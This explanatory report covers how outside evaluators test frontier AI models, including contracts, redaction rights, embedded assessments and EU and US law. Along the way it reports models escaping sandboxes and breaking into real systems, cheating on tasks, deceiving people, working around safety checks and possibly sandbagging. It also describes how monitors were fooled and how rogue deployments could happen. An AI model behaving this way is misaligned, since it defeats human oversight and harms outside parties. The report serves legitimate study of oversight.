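Refusing payment doesn't remove evaluators' dependence on developers, because even an unpaid evaluator needs access to the next model. METR takes no fees but still relies on developers for models and tokens. Even if Anthropic wasn't retaliating when AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1, this happened soon after AISI's embarrassing findings about Mythos 5, and other evaluators could conclude that such findings might put their own access at risk. Huo (2026), in the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, notes that the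 evaluation field's independence is in question even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with it.

Testers would be under less pressure to report favourably if they had long-term access agreements that developers couldn't cancel over an unfavourable report. Without such an agreement, readers can check whether a tester has ever published damaging findings about a developer and then received the developer's next model. For example, METR reported frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was still discussing further work with METR in September.

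### What OpenAI's contracts allow testers to publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers, so outsiders can check some of the terms as well as its general promises. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements but may use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they reveal no confidential information and get OpenAI's written approval first.

The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of "Non-Public Models" and any work a tester produced using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released that version to the general public by the proposed publication date. Once a model launches, this clause no longer covers results from the launch version. But testers often need early checkpoints and helpful-only versions, which may never launch, so results from them could remain confidential long afterwards.

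Another excerpt classifies all of a supplier's work product as confidential, along with the terms of the agreement itself. A tester bound by that clause would need OpenAI's agreement to tell readers which restrictions applied. A third excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts results obtained from publicly available versions. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they probably come from more than one type of contract, and it isn't clear which testers the two-year limit covers. Frontier models go out of date within months, so a report published two years late would be mostly of historical interest.

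OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are reasonable grounds, but the published excerpts don't limit its review to them, set a deadline for a decision, or mention a way to appeal.

OpenAI doesn't block every unfavourable report. It lists METR's and Irregular's reports on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1 among those published after its review, and METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol was unflattering. But a list of approved reports can't show how many OpenAI refused, delayed or softened. If OpenAI published how many drafts it had received, approved unchanged, edited and refused, readers could estimate b in the formula above instead of guessing.

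### The playbook and the September principles

In May 2026 OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluations, which includes advice on making results interpretable. OpenAI asks testers to specify whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models under the same conditions or testing safeguards. Each purpose calls for a different harness, OpenAI's word for a scaffold. OpenAI also asks testers to report the token budget, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the methods they used to get the best performance.

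The playbook also calls for checks for problems that could distort the score, including cheating, refusals, contaminated questions, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours once METR excluded successes that came from cheating. When Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to its retraining or block its release, the model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these samples, against none in the control condition, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, so the correct answers are less reassuring than they would otherwise be.

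Some of the advice also benefits OpenAI. The company asks outside testers to run its models in Codex, its own coding agent, at least as a baseline. This is sensible for measuring the most an OpenAI model can do, because many customers use its models that way. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing different companies' models. Because OpenAI builds Codex around its own models, it may suit them better than a rival's, so a tester making that comparison should try at least one other harness.

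The playbook's main omission is the relationship between the tester and the developer. Its list of things to disclose doesn't include who chose the tester, who paid, who reviewed the draft or what the developer removed. A developer could commission three reports and publish only one, and that one could still follow every recommendation. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, where the choice of setup matters most.

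OpenAI went further on 22 September with a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document's four areas for review and seven principles. One area is the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception or cheating. Another area is the company's safeguards, which assessors would test with grey-box access.

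杨 reports in *OpenAI新举措* that OpenAI had usually brought in outsiders just before a release but now wants them involved from training onwards. The company lists strong independence mechanisms among the necessary conditions and may have assessors work in its offices on the most sensitive material. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, both of which it had engaged to investigate how its models got into Hugging Face's systems.

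Constantin reports that the September principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A right to request redactions is weaker than the right of approval in the 2025 contracts because a tester can refuse a request, but much depends on how disagreements are resolved. OpenAI included dispute resolution and disclosure periods in the protocols for the four embedded evaluators it announced in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. However, researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

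Anthropic doesn't appear to have published comparable contract excerpts, so outsiders can't tell whether its testers have more freedom to publish than OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives its most detailed public conditions for outside testers, but these cover the security of cyber tests, not publication. The company has been fairly open about one proposed review, by METR, of incidents in which its models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the terms under discussion included access to all the transcripts and the ability to run the models concerned. This access would let METR look for incidents that Anthropic had missed or played down, instead of relying on Anthropic's selection.

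### Why developers want to control publication

Developers have good reasons for some of these controls. A report on a working jailbreak can help attackers, particularly if it appears before the developer has fixed the problem. Transcripts and reasoning can show competitors how a company trains its models. Third parties may also need protection. After the July incidents, Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had broken into.

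These reasons mostly justify withholding technical details for a limited time, and rarely justify hiding that a test took place or that the tester found something serious. A tester could immediately announce that it had found a serious flaw, with a severity rating, and publish the method once the flaw is fixed. In the worked example, this announcement would protect readers from false reassurance as much as the full report would.

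The time allowed for a fix also needs a limit. If a developer can delay a report until it has fixed the problem, the worst problems may stay secret longest because they are the hardest to fix. Software security researchers commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. AI testers could do the same, with exceptions for findings that would still be dangerous to publish.

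Trade secrets are a more difficult reason for redaction, because a developer can cite them for almost anything and outsiders can't easily check the claim. An independent reviewer with access to the confidential material could decide whether a proposed redaction was necessary. Without such a reviewer, a report could at least mark where the developer had removed something and give the general reason.

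### Tighter rules after the summer's incidents

The security of outside cyber tests became a practical problem in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and started searching its transcripts. It reviewed 141,006 runs and initially identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Models had broken into three organisations' real systems, and in the most serious case they reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

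The incidents happened in or through environments run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular found that OpenAI's models had got onto the internet in the same way, and that one of them had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular paused those evaluations.

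Anthropic also paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. On 31 August it announced that the tests had resumed under new conditions. These apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic also follows them internally. By default, the test environment must have no internet access. Before starting, testers should check that the model can't escape and that the task is solvable. Every prompt must specify what the model may and may not do, and a monitor must stop the run if the model goes outside those limits.

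On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to outside cyber tests rather than a general pause. The review would cover when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards, how to isolate and monitor tests, and when to stop them. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It planned to have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test the model's capabilities, and to recommend security controls to testing partners.

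The pause may have left outside testers little time to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September, the day after it announced that external tests had resumed. It hasn't said exactly when they restarted, so some testers may have had more than a day. The pause and the White House's request may both have contributed to AISI not testing the model.

The new conditions should prevent a lot of harm, and some of them also improve the evidence. Testers learn nothing about a model's ability when it fails an impossible task, so they learn more from a failure if they have checked that the task is solvable. Clear limits also make misconduct easier to judge than it was in AISI's July incident.

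The same rules make it harder to learn how models behave when instructions are vague, as they often are in ordinary use. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra overstepped far more often when the limits were unclear, but a tester following Anthropic's conditions would run only the simulations with clear limits. Stopping a run at the first violation also prevents the tester from seeing how far the model would have gone.

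The new rules also make it harder to compare models with their predecessors. AISI's July result for Mythos 5 came from a test with open internet access and unclear limits, so comparing a later model with it under the new rules would require testing Mythos 5 again.

Anthropic allows exceptions to the ban on internet access, but it will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. This is sensible after what happened, but it also gives the developer a say in whether an outsider may run the kind of test that produced the most embarrassing result of the summer. An agreed list of requirements would make refusals easier to judge, because a tester who met them all could point out that the developer had still refused.

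### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside testers also depend on what a developer's employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

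The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

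The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still give it information that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the policy and METR's agreement with OpenAI allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. Without that information, there isn't enough evidence to conclude either that OpenAI fired the researchers for helping METR or that METR had nothing to do with the firings.

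The dismissals may affect later evaluations whichever account is right. METR's assessments rely partly on employees' answers, which it can't always verify, and employees who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less. If their caution reduced an evaluator's chance of finding a serious flaw from 60% to 50%, a clean report in the worked example would leave an 11% chance of a flaw instead of 9%. The change is small for one report, but it would apply to every evaluation that depends on candid staff, and readers wouldn't see it. OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an approved evaluator and protecting anyone who follows them.

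### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had recently acted on damaging evidence from its own tests. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

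This is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can affect a release, because shelving the model meant giving up a launch in a competitive market. It should also make readers somewhat more confident in the models that OpenAI does release. Suppose its own tests would catch half of all serious flaws and it shelved every model that failed. A reader who initially put the chance of a serious flaw at 20% could lower that estimate to about 11% on seeing a release, and to about 5% after a clean report from the 60% tester. The 5% figure is based on the assumption that the outside tester doesn't tend to miss the same flaws as OpenAI, which is optimistic if OpenAI chose the tester or supplied the questions.

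One shelved model doesn't show how often OpenAI's tests miss a problem, or how many models it has released despite bad results. Outsiders can't examine GPT-6.1 Astra to find out how serious its faults were. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, outside testers would have to keep any results on the model confidential while it remained unreleased, unless OpenAI gave permission. The terms therefore restrict evidence most tightly for models that a developer considers too flawed to sell, and those models could best show whether outside testers would have caught the same problems.

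OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If OpenAI adjusted the model until it passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, a pass would be weaker evidence than usual, because a model can learn to do well on particular tests without behaving better elsewhere. Tests that OpenAI didn't use during development are more informative, and Gray Swan's private cheating scenarios, on which GPT-6.2 Astra did best, may be among them.

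## Embedded evaluators and legal rights of access

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer, with employee-like access to its systems, documents and staff. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators in, and by mid-November both companies had announced agreements. The agreements are voluntary, and their terms differ a good deal. The European Union's rules on outside evaluation leave most choices to the developer.

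### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst risks, because companies use their models internally long before selling them. During that time a misaligned model could start running copies of itself without the company's knowledge, or tamper with its successor's training. Apollo adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

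Other risks depend on the company as much as on the model. A developer may have a monitor that reliably spots sabotage but forget to run it on some internal tools, or its staff may ignore the alarms. Testers could not discover either problem by prompting the finished model.

Evaluators inside a company can also study a model's real work instead of staged tests. This gives them far more data, which helps them study behaviour too rare for an outside test to catch reliably, such as Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks.

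Some models never reach the stage when outsiders normally test them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example. A company can also keep a model for its own use indefinitely.

Companies still need their own safety staff. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, partly because internal teams know their systems so well. Embedding gives outsiders some of that knowledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

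### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR tried something close to this before either company made its promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and information, which it used for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

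METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed the agents' abilities by combining the companies' accounts of internal use with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

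To find out whether agents would attempt harm, METR collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

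METR also looked at whether the companies would notice an AI misbehaving. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of such an AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. The models' equivalent of those notes is their written reasoning, and METR learned from the companies that the architecture of their best models made it impossible to carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Outsiders with an ordinary account could not have run the experiment or obtained the architectural information.

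METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

These conclusions are about the four companies collectively, so readers can't use them to tell which company has the weakest monitoring. For part of the reassurance, METR relied on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. The reassurance also may not last. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in how well people could monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. OpenAI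 released the first of those models after METR's report. METR prefers to repeat such assessments of a company periodically, instead of assessing each model once at release.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

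Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR considers the removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself.

The first results show what such terms mean in practice. METR published three reviews of Anthropic's work in the three weeks after the announcement, one of them under older terms:

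| Published | Subject | Anthropic's rights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | To veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor edits after feedback |
| 5 November | Automated research section of the same report | To redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| 5 November | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | To redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

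The October review had the weakest formal protection, but nothing was removed from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the review was fairly lightweight. They had therefore seen less that Anthropic might want to remove. The November reviews drew on far more confidential material, and as a result much of the evidence in one of them was removed from the published version. Deeper access probably makes an evaluator's conclusions more reliable but harder for others to check.

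METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where experts might disagree.

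The two organisations also describe the terms differently. Anthropic promised narrow categories of redaction, whereas METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information in the November reviews. METR may have done this work partly under an earlier agreement, or the categories may be wider than "narrow" suggests. METR's description is the better guide to the November reviews because it covers them specifically.

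Anthropic let METR publish a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have led with that conclusion, and Anthropic could not reasonably have called it a trade secret.

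Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face in October. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, but a single exercise demands less of a developer than hosting a team of evaluators in its office.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November the company announced its first agreements, which NPR described as apparently much more restrictive than that. The four evaluators have different tasks:

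| Evaluator | What it examines | What OpenAI agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, and researchers to give context |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal activity reveals during training | Work with OpenAI's researchers, using Goodfire's own software |
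| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its monitors missed | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and gaming of the reward | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

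(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for good results.)

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitors again. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check unless Goodfire publishes findings that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

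Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest terms for embedded evaluators. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It must request any further access, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

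Transluce controls the text of its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though at least one such model is part of the pilot.

The second restriction is more serious, because risks from unreleased models are a large part of the case for embedding. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived people, the public wouldn't learn this from its report. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions there. The findings therefore reach people with authority over the company, but the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

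Apollo Research's team of six has four months and plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. It protects readers from false reassurance by letting Apollo tell them when a report omits something important.

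OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo needs either formal confirmation from the company or its own independent evidence. The restriction has some justification, since an engineer's casual remark may be wrong. But candid remarks are also one of the main things an embedded evaluator can get that a remote one can't. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

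Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the pilots don't meet Altman's pledge. He finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord's promise seems easier to keep, because a company can partner with an evaluator without giving it much access.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

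In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole pilot assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

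OpenAI's November announcement offers some support to both sides. It described the access as covering "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage of a two-stage assessment, so OpenAI never promised access to everything at once. But it also listed four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Examining one part of one model's training could support the first claim for that part, but it would provide almost no evidence about what models had done during internal use.

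Suppose that training has five parts, that a serious flaw is equally likely to arise in any of them, and that Apollo can examine only one part, where it would find 60% of flaws. If there were a serious flaw, Apollo would have a 12% chance of finding it. A clean report would therefore lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 18%, compared with 9% if Apollo could examine all five parts equally well. A reader who knew only that six experts had spent four months inside OpenAI would probably be far more reassured.

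Apollo could complain in public, so readers know about the disagreement before the reports come out. The contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 required some testers to keep the terms of their agreements confidential.

### How much assurance an inside look provides

Readers can't tell from words such as "audit" and "embedded" how much to believe an assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make the rigour of different assessments comparable. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system. A reader could reasonably believe that the system matched the company's claims at the time, assuming the company hadn't misled the auditors. AAL-4 is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, so a reader could drop that assumption and expect auditors to notice later changes. AAL-2 and AAL-3 should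 fall between the two in how much readers have to rely on the company's honesty.

Transluce's six-week arrangement, in which OpenAI decides what the team can see, would rank near the bottom of this scale. METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks stronger because its access is broader, but a company that wanted to hide something from METR could probably still do so. An employee-like account gives access only to what ordinary employees can see, and companies already keep some projects from most of their staff.

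When the paper appeared in January 2026, even the best outside assessments lacked features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. METR's work since then has partly filled that gap but has done little about deception.

The AI Evaluator Forum's more modest standard, AEF-1, sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare agreements without piecing the terms together from announcements and social media.

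Anthropic and Apollo have also published criteria that can be used to judge the current agreements. Anthropic argues that evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models and independence from the company, which includes holding no equity in it. Transluce does well on independence because it takes no payment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. By Apollo's own account, its OpenAI pilot falls short on access. The influence of the findings is still unknown because none of the four pilots has yet produced a finding that OpenAI would have to act on.

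### Objections to embedding

People may mistake access for evidence. A developer gets favourable headlines for announcing an embedded team before the team has tested anything, and access doesn't make someone good at finding flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, on the importance of expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Embedded teams' tests are especially hard to repeat because almost nobody else has the same access.

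Apollo proposes organising the work around the developer's own safety claims. The evaluator takes a specific claim, such as that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, and tries to verify or falsify it. This should prevent a team from spending four months at a developer and reporting only that the staff cooperated. It also makes gaps visible, because claims the evaluator couldn't assess stay on the list. But a developer can avoid making the claims it would find hardest to defend, so evaluators should also be able to add their own.

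Dependence on the host is harder to deal with. Embedded evaluators work at the company's desks, on its computers, and need its goodwill to be invited back. The company may be able to see which files they open. People also move between evaluators and developers. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, and Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI. Such experience makes collaboration easier, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at the host company has a reason to be gentle. The prospect of a buyout can have the same effect on a whole organization. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

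Some of the agreements include measures to limit these pressures. OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Such measures help reduce the influence of jobs and money, but the developer still decides whom to invite next. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic about the early warning threshold is better evidence of independence than any policy, though one disagreement can't show how METR would behave if its access were at risk.

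Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. However, a bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank can't refuse entry or redact the findings. METR has no such powers and is there because Anthropic invited it. METR does publish its conclusions, whereas bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential.

Embedded evaluators could also leak secrets, by accident or because someone targets them. METR's security lapses earlier in 2026 show that developers have reason to worry about this. But embedding is in some ways safer than remote access, since evaluators can work on the host's machines and don't need to keep copies. The larger risk is probably what they learn and remember, which redaction can't prevent. A developer can manage that risk as it does with its own staff, through vetting and confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's right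 to approve Transluce's team is reasonable for this purpose, provided OpenAI doesn't use it to keep out critics.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce what it calls systemic risks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and couldn't find any.

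A developer can use the first exception only if the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than its predecessor's and there are no known differences that would raise the risk. A clearly more capable model therefore shouldn't qualify. But the developer makes the initial judgment, although an outside evaluator could often help to compare the models. A model can also behave worse than its predecessor without scoring higher on a light set of benchmarks. The second exception should become harder to use as more evaluators become available, although a developer could still reject them as unqualified.

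Under the Code, developers choose the outside evaluators. They send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. This must include any available reports by the outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none. The public may get only a summary.

Since August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and fine a provider that refuses. This right of access doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of the tester. It is narrower than embedding, because the Commission can use it only to enforce the Act or investigate systemic risks, and has to protect trade secrets in what it publishes.

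The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it is harder to apply to a model that a company never releases. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the AI Act and California's frontier AI law. The framework applies its risk process to some internal models, but only for the risk that they get around human oversight. California's law requires large developers to describe how they use third-party assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

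### The voluntary system in the United States

At the federal level, testing under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmarking process. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some technical details should stay secret but argues that the government should publish the kinds of capability that bring a model into the framework, the standard of evidence and the process for deciding. Otherwise a developer can't predict before a training run ends whether its model will face a review.

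CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that the company's work with CAISI and AISI led to concrete improvements in its systems. But developers can leave these partnerships, so they don't give testers a right of access. The White House's request that AISI wait its turn also showed that a government can narrow a foreign tester's access without passing a law.

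The routes differ in who picks the tester and who learns the result:

| Route | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | Anthropic and METR in full; the public with redactions |
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | OpenAI and its board committee in full; the public only for released models, with redactions |
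| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
| The Commission's own evaluation | The Commission | The Commission, which decides what to publish within confidentiality rules |
| US federal framework | The government | The government, with classified benchmarking |
| Testing through a public account | The tester | Anyone the tester tells |

Governments could take over more of this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a developer's proposal for a new industry of private assessors and points out that, with only about five frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The number of companies is a good argument, since a small public team could cover them all. But government assessors could still be subject to political influence, and a government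 that buys or promotes its own country's models has interests too. Publishing the results of both public and private assessors would make it easier to notice when either was too lenient.

### Protection for people who test without permission

Most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so researchers who test a public model without an invitation risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would stop companies from closing researchers' accounts because of the research. Universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance to keep ordinary attackers from claiming the same protection.

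Signatories to the EU Code agree to give some independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for their testing or what they publish. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not misusing personal data and following the company's disclosure policy. That policy can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, so a developer can't hold back a finding for however long a fix takes. But evaluators have to apply to the developer for this access, and those whose applications fail have much weaker protection.

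US copyright law restricts breaking technical locks on software, and American researchers asked for an exemption for research on generative AI. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, largely because the researchers' main problem was that companies controlled their accounts, and an exemption wouldn't have stopped a company from closing one. Congress could require developers to tolerate good-faith testing, and require researchers to report dangerous findings privately first. This would make it safer for researchers to test a public model such as Fable, but they would still need an invitation to test Mythos.
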